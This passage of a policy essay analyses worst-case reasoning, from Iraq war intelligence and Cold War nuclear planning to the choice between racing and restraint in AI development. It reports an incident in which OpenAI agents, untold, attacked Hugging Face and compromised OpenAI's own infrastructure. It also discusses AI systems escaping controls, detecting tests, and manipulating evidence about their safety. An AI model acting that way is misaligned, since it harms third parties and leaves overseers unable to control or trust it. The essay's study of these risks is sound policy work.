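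The American government's own search found that Iraq did not have the weapons. It had essentially destroyed its stocks soon after the 1991 Gulf War and had closed its last biological weapons plant by 1996. Stern and Wiener attribute the mistake partly to the fact that Western analysts had earlier underestimated several countries' weapons programmes, including Iraq's in 1991, and had then failed to prevent the attacks of 2001. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, observed that analysts also have a personal reason to be pessimistic, because they are heroes if a bleak warning comes true, and people are too relieved to blame them if it does not.

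Even if the intelligence about Iraq's weapons had been accurate, it would not have been enough to justify the war, because an invasion had dangers of its own. Hussein might have used the weapons or given them to terrorists once he expected to lose power. After the invasion, Iraqi authorities reported the theft of 380 tons of high explosives that international inspectors had sealed. The war may also have helped terrorists to recruit and encouraged Iran and North Korea to seek nuclear weapons faster as a deterrent. Some of these risks were foreseeable. Before the war, *Preemption in Iraq*, a paper from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, warned that an attack might distract from the fight against terrorism or even cause more terrorism.

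Kenneth Pollack, an advocate of the war, answered the charge of haste by arguing that the choice was between a costly war now and an unimaginably worse one later, after Iraq had acquired a nuclear weapon. Stern and Wiener accept that even a low probability of such weapons could have justified war if the expected costs and side effects had also been low. They doubt that anyone in government carefully weighed the risk against those costs and side effects, and recommend an expert review in the White House like the one for environmental regulations.

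Such a review might have helped, but one of their own examples shows how it could fail. A 2003 cost-benefit study by Davis and colleagues favoured the war, forecasting $125 billion in spending and about 35,000 deaths over some 30 years. By 2005, another study estimated, the war had already cost $268 billion and killed about 32,000 people. Davis and colleagues had also left out the possibility that the war would increase terrorism, and omitting such an important risk can make a precaution look safer than it is.

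### Possibility and probability in theories of war

Scholars of international relations disagree about whether states normally plan for the worst. In *Dueling Realisms*, Brooks (1997) finds two incompatible answers within realism, the school of thought in which states compete for power and security with no higher government to protect them.

Neorealists, who follow the theorist Kenneth Waltz, assume that states respond to the mere possibility of attack. They argue that losing a war can destroy a state, that nobody can be sure what another state intends or how long those intentions will last, and that only military preparation offers real protection. They therefore expect governments to put military security first whenever it conflicts with economic growth. Brooks compares this to minimax, which is maximin applied to losses.

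The rival view, which Brooks calls postclassical realism, assumes that states respond to the probability of attack, so a government may accept a small military risk for a large economic gain. The probability depends on factors such as technology and geography, as well as the size of each side's forces.

Brooks's main criticism of neorealism is that the absence of a world government does not by itself make worst-case planning rational. Neorealists also have to assume that states are extremely fearful. A state that plans for the worst case has reason to attack any rising power that might one day become aggressive, while a state that weighs probabilities has reason to start a costly war only when future aggression is reasonably likely.

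McNamara's planning fits neither theory neatly. He ignored Soviet intentions, as a neorealist would expect, but he judged which cases were plausible. Brooks looked for clearer tests in what states did after the Cold War. Neorealists expected Germany and Japan to build up their armed forces to balance American power, but German defence spending fell every year from 1990, and Japan approved significant cuts in 1995.

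His most striking case is Ukraine, which inherited nuclear weapons from the Soviet Union. The neorealist John Mearsheimer predicted in 1993 that Ukraine would keep them, given its disputes with a much stronger Russia. Ukraine gave them up instead, and the last of its 1,900 warheads left the country in June 1996. Keeping them would have been expensive, and Ukraine would have lost Western aid and trade. In return for disarming, it received a pledge of more than $900 million from the United States, along with relief from its oil and gas debts to Russia.

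### The missing comparison

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. These attacks show that the danger was real. They do not refute Brooks, who was explaining how states make decisions, and Ukraine did accept a military risk for economic reasons. Many people conclude that Ukraine should have kept its nuclear weapons, and they may be right, but nobody can observe what would have happened. Russia might never have invaded, or it might have attacked in the 1990s, when Ukraine was poor and would have had less Western support.

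It is unclear whether worst-case planning worked in the Cold War. The United States built a very large nuclear force, and the Soviet Union never attacked. The size of the force may have prevented an attack, but a much smaller force might have been enough, or Soviet leaders may never have intended to attack. The two superpowers may also have been lucky.

Stern and Wiener acknowledge that it is very difficult to tell whether terrorist attacks would have been more or less frequent without the Iraq war. People can, however, check the factual claims behind a worst-case argument. Satellites could count Soviet missiles, and inspectors could search Iraq for weapons. Those checks discredited both alarms, but they could not show how the Soviet Union would have treated an America with 300 ICBMs instead of 1,000, or what Hussein would have done if he had stayed in power.

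## Whether the case for restraint and the case for racing are the same argument

American officials used worst-case reasoning to justify building more missiles and invading Iraq. People who want to slow AI down often reason in much the same way. In simplified form, for a government that can only race or hold back, the two arguments run as follows:

| Step | For restraint | For racing |
|---|---|---|
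| Premise 1 | Racing might lead to loss of control, which would be intolerable. | Restraint might lead to rival domination, which would be intolerable. |
| Premise 2 | Nobody can rule this out. | Nobody can rule this out. |
| Premise 3 | A government must reject any policy that might lead to an intolerable outcome. | A government must reject any policy that might lead to an intolerable outcome. |
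| Conclusion | The government must hold back. | The government must race. |

For anyone who accepts the first two premises in both columns, premise 3 forbids both policies, which is the paralysis Sunstein described. Premise 3 is the easiest to give up, since it lets a government reject a policy without checking whether the alternative is better.

To use maximin, an advocate of restraint has to claim that holding back cannot lead to anything as bad as loss of control, and an advocate of racing has to claim that racing cannot lead to anything as bad as domination by a rival. At most one of these claims can be true, because the first implies that loss of control is worse than domination and the second implies the reverse. Both are false in the four-state example, where each policy can end at 0.

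### Who argues for restraint

The Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Its context paragraph lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to national security risks and human extinction.

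The first signatories were politically mixed. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The statement includes no probability of extinction, so people with very different estimates could sign it.

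It also leaves out domination by a rival. One signatory explained in Asia Times that the statement asks for a global ban rather than the temporary pause requested in the 2023 open letter. If every country obeyed a global ban, nobody would have to fear a rival's superintelligence, but a government deciding whether to stop alone does not have that assurance.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Lifland (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating a slowdown. The main goal is to prevent the development of existentially dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. But Lifland also takes rival domination seriously, and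 would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China" if talks failed and the Chinese government was determined to race.

### Who argues for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world would depend on who built it first. He also feared losing control of AI. He thought a comfortable lead would let the United States spend some of its extra time on safety, while a close race would leave no time for it.

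Within the US government, Bessent came close to premise 1 of the argument for racing when he remarked that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won. On 29 September 2026 President Trump met technology executives at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord. Trump's position on China was less firm than that headline suggests, since he favoured "minimum guardrails" after meeting Xi in November.

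Anthropic, which often warns about losing control of AI, also makes a version of this argument. In an essay about two possible futures for the United States and China in 2028, it argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Anthropic wants the United States not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

### Amodei's reasons for slowing down without stopping

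*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) warns in a single sentence that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers and that building it too fast is reckless. It proposes "pacing", or giving companies enough time to make their models safe while training and technical progress continue.

Amodei changed his mind about speed for two reasons. Since roughly the summer of 2026, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

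He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more about what can go wrong from current models. He believes they could greatly reduce the danger if slowing down gave them even one or two more years before models reached critical capability levels.

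In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still called pausing or stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. On the day he published the essay, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This is a much narrower step than pausing development.

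Amodei argues that the danger of AI depends on how carefully people build it, and that the right choices can make the danger very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. His case for pacing depends on lowering the probability of disaster, so it is incompatible with maximin, which gives a very small chance of losing control as much weight as a large one.

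Amodei and Lifland fear the same catastrophes, but their main disagreement is about how long safety research needs. Lifland thinks that making the danger very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably requires an international agreement.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

AI companies face a similar choice when they decide how much to spend on safety while others move ahead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy for models that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under the framework, if another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require".

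OpenAI may weaken its safeguards if a competitor makes an unsafe release, but it must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened. It must also judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI allows this because such a release would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve.

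Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision when OpenAI introduced it. The provision may not last, because OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise from its original policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models became more dangerous. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". People still dispute what the promise meant. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter acknowledges that the earlier wording did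 not explicitly mention a unilateral pause, but finds it odd to read it as applying only if other companies delayed too.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, describes a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. An appendix therefore ties its promises to what it knows about competitors:

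| What Anthropic knows | What it promises for a "highly capable" model |
|---|---|
| It has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay as needed until it does |
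| A competitor is close, and its protections are weak or unknown | No promise to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row is the situation that advocates of racing worry about most, and Anthropic leaves open what it would do there. It may soon have to apply these rules. A model counts as highly capable if it passes a threshold for automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model had not met it, though it was uncertain.

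OpenAI and Anthropic have different rules for when they lack information about competitors. OpenAI keeps its full safeguards in force, because it can weaken them only after a competitor's release is confirmed. Anthropic's promises to delay do not apply, because they require evidence that competitors are either far behind or careful.

Both companies' reasons concern the shared danger from AI rather than domination by a foreign state. They argue that holding back may not prevent the catastrophe it is meant to prevent, as in state 4 of the example. Once a competitor had made the worst outcome possible, strict maximin would give a company no reason to keep any safeguards. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective makes sense only if a second unsafe system would make a catastrophe more likely.

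### How bad and how lasting each catastrophe is

Someone who accepts the argument for restraint can reject the argument for racing by arguing that extinction is worse than foreign rule, which might end. That ranking is plausible but open to doubt, because AI could make a tyranny permanent and losing control of AI might not kill everyone.

"Intolerable" also covers outcomes of very different severity. The hijacked internet that Amodei describes would be a disaster, but people could recover from it. Even OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes events far smaller than extinction. Rival domination might mean anything from unfavourable trade rules to a permanent world dictatorship. An advocate of either policy can make it look safer by comparing a mild version of the catastrophe it risks with an extreme version of the one it is meant to prevent.

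Even if everyone agreed that loss of control was the worse outcome, a country that held back alone could not reliably prevent it. The difference in severity is therefore a much better argument for a global ban, such as the one in the 2025 statement, than for a pause by one country.

### Who suffers from each catastrophe

Racing protects a country's own people from domination by putting everyone else, who have not agreed to this, at greater risk from uncontrollable AI.

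Officials can answer that they have a special duty to their own citizens, who would suffer from either catastrophe. Domination might also harm more than one side, because a regime with decisive power could oppress its own people and the rest of the world indefinitely.

Any country can also use the argument for racing. If domination by a rival is intolerable, Chinese officials can justify racing against the United States on the same premises, and the Chinese experts whom Qi quotes already see American AI policy as an attempt to preserve hegemony. Anthropic would reply that the leading country's political system matters because democracies would set better rules. That is a reasonable claim about how bad each outcome would be, but a Chinese government is unlikely to accept it, and people in other countries could not vote an American government out.

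The two arguments differ in what would happen if every government followed them, and this difference doesn't depend on any probabilities. If every government followed the argument for restraint, nobody would race and neither catastrophe would occur, whereas if every government followed the argument for racing, all of them would race, with little time for safety. However, a government chooses only its own policy, and its worst case includes a rival that races, so the difference is a strong reason to seek an agreement but a weak reason to hold back without one.

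### How good the evidence is for each chain of events

Each catastrophe requires several steps. Loss of control happens only if developers build much more capable systems, those systems act against human interests and escape the controls on them, and people cannot stop them afterwards. Rival domination happens only if the rival overtakes a country that holds back, gains decisive power from its lead, uses that power to dominate others, and stays dominant.

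The attack on Hugging Face is direct evidence for some steps towards loss of control, but not for the last. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face, and that the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so the incident does not show how often models would do this in ordinary use.

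Some of the evidence is more reassuring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the models it covers are "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment (a tendency to act against what people intend) that the company has failed to notice. It also lists reasons this could be wrong, including that models may know when people are testing them and that their behaviour may change suddenly as they grow more capable.

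The most doubtful step in the argument about rival domination is the one from an AI lead to decisive power. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policy came to focus on the fear that China would reach human-level AI first and gain "unspecified advantages". The word "unspecified" is a fair criticism, because an advantage must be very large to be decisive. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines could still retaliate against a rival with better AI. The rival might also need years to turn its AI into weapons and factories, while other countries copied or stole its models.

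Advocates of racing can point to cyberattacks as one route to such an advantage. In OpenAI's framework, a model has "critical" cyber capability if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI warns that such a model could lead to catastrophe if someone used it to hack military or industrial systems. By August 2026, eWeek was reporting that OpenAI's models had reached that level. That report makes a serious military advantage more credible, but does not show that anyone could disable a whole nuclear arsenal.

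History supports the argument for racing more than the argument for restraint. States with better technology have conquered others many times, whereas no AI system has ever taken over a country. But past conquerors did not face opponents with nuclear weapons that could destroy their cities within an hour.

Demanding proof of the final steps before acting would be a mistake, because a government might get proof that a lead in AI was decisive only after its rival had used that lead. The same reasoning applies equally to loss of control, since proof that people cannot stop an AI system might arrive only after they have tried and failed. It therefore supports premise 2 in both arguments and gives no reason to prefer one policy over the other.

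The overall probability can also be very uncertain even when there is good evidence for the early steps. Suppose a chain has four steps, and that, given the steps before them, the first two each have a probability of 90% while the last two could each be anywhere from 5% to 50%. The whole chain then has a probability between about 0.2% and 20%. This roughly describes both catastrophes. The evidence for the early steps towards loss of control is more direct and more recent, which is a good reason to take that danger seriously but not enough to show that it is the more likely catastrophe.

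### Whether a policy provokes the rival

Racing in AI may provoke a rival, as McNamara described for nuclear weapons, and each side may then cut back on safety to keep up.

Restraint can also backfire by tempting a rival to seize a lead that had seemed out of reach. Lifland hopes a pause would convince China that the United States was serious, but Chinese officials might instead see it as a chance to catch up. Or they might stick to their existing plans regardless, as Harold Brown thought the Soviets did.

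Part of the provocation may come from how officials describe the contest. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports restricting chip exports to China but thinks an aggressively adversarial framing is unlikely to lead to good outcomes. A government could keep its restrictions and stop talking about victory, though Chinese officials would probably pay more attention to the restrictions than to the wording.

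The safer policy can depend on how the rival responds. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI is uncontrollable at racing speed, in which case racing ends in catastrophe, and that restraint ends in catastrophe whenever the rival races. If the rival had a 60% chance of racing whatever the government did, racing would be safer. If restraint lowered that chance to 20%, restraint would be safer. If restraint instead tempted the rival and raised the chance to 80%, the case for racing would be even stronger than it was at 60%.

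Maximin gives the same answer with all these figures, because in every case the rival might race. A government that uses maximin has no reason to care whether its policy calms or provokes the rival, unless it can completely rule out one of the rival's responses. Provocation is an important difference between the arguments, but only because it changes how likely the rival is to race.

### Whether a government can change its mind

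A government can end a pause, but it cannot undo the release of an AI system that nobody can stop. Lifland's plan relies on this difference, because the United States would pause first and resume only if negotiations failed. The ban in the 2025 statement would be harder to end, since its conditions don't cover what to do if another country breaks it.

Advocates of racing can reply that a lost lead may be just as hard to recover, especially if AI speeds up AI research, and that racing is reversible until someone builds the dangerous system. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind in August 2026, and Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it became convinced that safe AI was impossible. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said one of its pauses hurt it competitively and argued that a company holding back alone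 can lose ground.

Both policies therefore have a point of no return, which a government needs to recognise before reaching it. A rival's progress is partly visible in new data centres and published models, although a secret programme could hide some of it. Dangerous AI systems may be harder to monitor, because Anthropic warns in its policy that systems able to automate AI research might also be able to deceive people and manipulate evidence about their own safety. This gives restraint an advantage, since a government that holds back is more likely to notice its mistake in time.

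Reversibility can affect a maximin comparison directly by changing the scores, but only if reversing the pause is certain to work. In the four-state example, suppose a government that pauses always notices when its rival races and resumes in time to score 60 in state 2 instead of 0. If the government can also exclude state 4, the lowest score is 60 for the pause and 0 for racing, so maximin favors the pause. If the government might notice too late, the worst score in state 2 is 0 again and the pause loses its advantage.

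### Who has to prove what

The 2025 statement puts the burden of proof on people who want to build superintelligence, since the ban it calls for would stay until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely. Regulators often put the same burden on makers of medicines and aircraft. Developers create the danger and know the most about their own systems, so it seems fair to expect them to show that the systems are safe.

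OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* supports requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success. OpenAI wants this documentation to develop into safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk, but concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

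As the discussion of pesticides showed, refusing permission does not preserve the status quo when a rival can continue. An advocate of restraint can answer that a government is more responsible for a catastrophe it causes than for one it fails to prevent. A government that races and loses control has built the system that does the harm, while one that holds back and falls under foreign rule is harmed by someone else's decision. Many people think this distinction matters in ordinary morality, and a government can apply it without estimating probabilities.

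The distinction is weaker for governments, because protecting citizens from foreign attack is one of their main duties. Leaders who disarmed their country and then saw it conquered could not excuse themselves by blaming the invader. The distinction still matters for people in other countries, who have no reason to accept a greater risk of extinction to protect someone else's lead. Even a government that decides to race therefore has a duty to limit the dangers its own programme creates.

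Anyone who assigns a burden of proof also has to say how much proof is enough. Lifland asks for high confidence that AI will be safe, while Amodei accepts that nobody can reduce the risk to zero. Since neither side could meet a demand for certainty, any workable standard has to set an acceptable level of risk, which requires some estimate of probability.

### Which differences matter to maximin

A difference between the two arguments matters under maximin only if it changes how bad the worst outcome is. A difference in the severity of the catastrophes changes this directly. A difference in how many people suffer can also change it, if a government counts the lives of foreigners. A guaranteed way to reverse a policy could make its worst outcome less bad, but no government can guarantee that it would reverse course in time.

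Severity is therefore the only one of the six differences that clearly matters under maximin. It cannot settle the choice for a country acting alone, because loss of control and domination both remain possible whether the country races or holds back.

Better reasons for choosing between restraint and racing are the strength of the evidence, the rival's likely response and the chance of correcting a mistake. All of these involve probabilities, even if only as rough comparisons. They somewhat favour restraint when a rival is likely to reciprocate and the country has enough of a lead to resume development in time. They favour racing when the rival is close behind and likely to continue regardless, provided that AI built at that speed is likely to stay under control. An official who insists that probabilities are irrelevant cannot use any of these reasons, and has no good answer to an opponent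 who makes the same argument about the other catastrophe.

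## Policies meant to limit both catastrophes

Race and Restraint tie partly because they are the only two policies in the four-state example. A third policy is conditional restraint, in which a government holds back as long as its rival does but keeps its research close enough to the frontier to follow if the rival races.

| State | Race | Restraint | Conditional restraint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. AI is controllable and the rival holds back | 100 | 80 | 85 |
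| 2. AI is controllable and the rival races | 90 | 0 | 50 |
| 3. AI is uncontrollable at speed and the rival holds back | 0 | 80 | 70 |
| 4. AI is uncontrollable at speed and the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 80 | 90 | 40 |

Conditional restraint scores slightly higher than Restraint in state 1, because a government near the frontier gets some of AI's benefits sooner. It scores slightly lower in state 3, because staying ready to race is expensive and makes the rival nervous. The two policies differ most in state 2, where Conditional restraint lets the government start late but catch up before the rival can dominate it. No policy helps in state 4.

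Under maximin, all three policies still tie at 0 unless the government can rule out state 4. Minimax regret easily picks conditional restraint. Leximin picks it too, and an analyst can't reverse the leximin result by dividing the states, because conditional restraint fails only where the other two policies also fail.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI is uncontrollable at racing speed and, independently, a 20% chance that the rival races. Conditional restraint then ends in catastrophe 6% of the time, compared with 30% for Race and 20% for Restraint. Maxmin expected utility is less favourable to conditional restraint. If the chance of uncontrollable AI is at most 30%, Race ranks first under this rule when the rival's chance of racing could be above about 27%, because Race scores 40 points more than conditional restraint in state 2. That threshold rises to about 91% if both catastrophes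 score −900 instead of 0.

All these results assume that a government can carry out conditional restraint. It has to notice in time that its rival is racing, catch up, and stay near the frontier without building the uncontrollable AI it is trying to avoid. If it could realistically follow too late, the analysis has to include a version of state 2 in which conditional restraint scores 0. The policy's largest regret is then 90, and Race is again the minimax-regret choice. This possibility matters less to a government that uses probabilities. An even chance of failing to catch up raises the chance of catastrophe from 6% to 13%, which is still lower than under either of the other policies.

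### Preparing to survive a rival's lead

Policies can make restraint safer by making a rival's lead less dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND, proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities. The strategy is meant to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down, and it draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

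Their RAND colleague Mazarr describes a similar strategy in more detail in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He attributes the nuclear peace to each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. For AI, he recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening data centres, protecting critical infrastructure, and training people to cope with disruption, so that no rival could expect to win through a sudden AI-powered attack. The United States and China would also promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would watch China's progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind.

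Mazarr offers this as an alternative to "mutual assured AI malfunction", a 2025 proposal in which states would sabotage any rival that tried to achieve AI dominance. He thinks such threats lack credibility because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons, and neither would know when to strike.

Resilience mainly limits rival domination. In the four-state example, it would raise the score for Restraint in state 2, because a rival with better AI still couldn't impose its will. This works only if the rival's lead in AI gives it a limited advantage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields, and he acknowledges that a single profound threshold would change the situation. Amodei now describes AI as passing human abilities in one domain after another, and faster than before, which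 makes a gradual transition harder to rely on.

Resilience protects much less against loss of control. Better-protected computers would limit the damage from an escaped swarm of agents. But the Rideout strategy would not slow AI development, and Mazarr wants the United States to keep pace, so State 3 remains dangerous.

Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that even a government that cares only about competition has a reason to manage AI's risks. He expects damaging AI accidents to become common, so the winner will be whoever keeps the most benefit after accident losses. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose advanced AI brings a country 100 points of benefit a year. A country that gets it first but loses 60 points a year to accidents keeps 40. One that gets it two years later but loses only 20 keeps 80, and its total benefit catches up four years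 after the first country started. The argument applies only to accidents that a country can recover from, so it doesn't cover an AI system that nobody can ever stop.

### Waiting periods before models help build their successors

AI companies use their newest models to help develop the next ones, which could make progress too fast for people to supervise. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Amodei said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

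A waiting period is meant to limit loss of control by slowing this cycle and giving people time to test each model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how it might work. A developer would send an outside auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving swarms of agents, take longer to find. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early to counter a model already doing harm.

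The estimated delays are short:

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

The figures for automation come from Lifland and are medians of wide distributions. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The figures for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress and so does not independently confirm Lifland's result.

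Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is small because research continues during the wait, using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They conclude that the proposal would not gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's 14 days to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon instead of stopping the car.

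A short wait uses up little of a country's lead. The 60-to-90-day version is a harder choice because a delay of 3.5 to 5 months could use up most of an American research lead of only a few months, unless China slowed down too. A wait long enough to matter for safety may therefore increase the risk of domination.

Stronger measures have the same problem. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest barring models from assisting AI research until perhaps nine months after they finish training. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead cap the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover,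 and would use it to set up a more lasting policy. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) concludes that caps are about as good as delays or slightly better, and that the two would ideally be combined, because a cap slows progress immediately and a delay has more effect in the long term.

Both measures also require someone to check what companies do with their computers. A company could obey a waiting period on the machines that auditors watch and break it on others. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore proposes that companies report how they use their computing power and that outside auditors verify the reports.

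### Pausing, negotiating and resuming

The AI Futures Project's larger plan starts with the American pause that Lifland recommends, and the next step depends on China. The project prefers Plan A, in which the United States and China regulate AI through a joint system that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls the linchpin of the plan. In the project's *AI 2040*, a scenario written as a recommendation and not a prediction, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If talks fail, the United States would switch to Plan B, the slow resumption that Lifland describes, while trying to slow China down.

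This proposal is the closest of those considered here to conditional restraint. An agreement would limit both catastrophes, because neither country would race. Plan B is meant to prevent domination if there is no agreement, but it is likely to be much less safe. Lifland expects the safety work to take far longer than the American lead would last, so the United States would resume with a smaller lead and most of that work still to do. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that halting progress only to resume it from a worse position looks like a blunder.

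The American lead may be easier to keep than this suggests. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that America's real advantage is its AI computing power, about nine times China's, rather than its research lead of a few months.

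Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. The American company could therefore give up some speed and still keep up. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company before any cap puts 64% of its computing power into making AI more capable. If the Chinese company did that while the American one kept to a 15% cap, the American company would have about four-fifths as much computing power for this research as its rival, and its lead would shrink slowly.

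Parrack considers several ways the advantage could disappear. China might pool its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. If five American companies shared the national total equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project. Export controls on chips might also fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. Parrack defends slowing research while companies continue to deploy AI, so the argument supports a cap better than a complete pause.

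### A limit that moves with the evidence

Any government that slows its companies down has to decide when to let them go further, though the companies usually know more about their systems than officials do. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024, revised November 2025), Koh and Sanguanmoo work out what a regulator should do if it plans for the worst case of what a firm might learn.

In their model, a firm develops a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. Further development increases the benefit or harm, and development can't be undone. The firm and the regulator both learn as development proceeds, but the firm learns at least as much as the regulator. The regulator is also more cautious, perhaps because the firm would not bear all the losses from a disaster. Since the regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or how much risk it will accept, it looks for the rule whose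 worst result across those possibilities is best.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator should let the firm develop the technology up to a limit, without taxes or subsidies, and forbid development beyond it. The limit is the point at which the regulator would stop if it controlled development itself. The regulator raises the limit as it gets evidence of safety and lowers it as it gets evidence of danger.

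If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than direct control by the regulator. Because this case is possible, no rule can guarantee a better result than direct control would achieve. Letting the firm develop freely up to the limit guarantees a result at least that good. If the firm reaches the limit, the result is the same as under direct control. If the firm stops early because of something it has learned, the regulator, which is more cautious, would also want to stop if it had the same information, so the firm's extra knowledge can only help.

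The limit has to be strict because a firm can become confident enough to continue but not confident enough to satisfy the regulator, which Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose, for example, that the firm will continue if the technology is at least 80% likely to be safe, while the regulator requires 95%. Both initially think safety is 70% likely. The firm then runs a private test that a safe technology always passes and a dangerous one passes half the time. If the technology passes, the firm becomes about 82% confident that it is safe and continues, although the regulator would have stopped. The regulator can't tell this case from one where the firm has found much stronger evidence.

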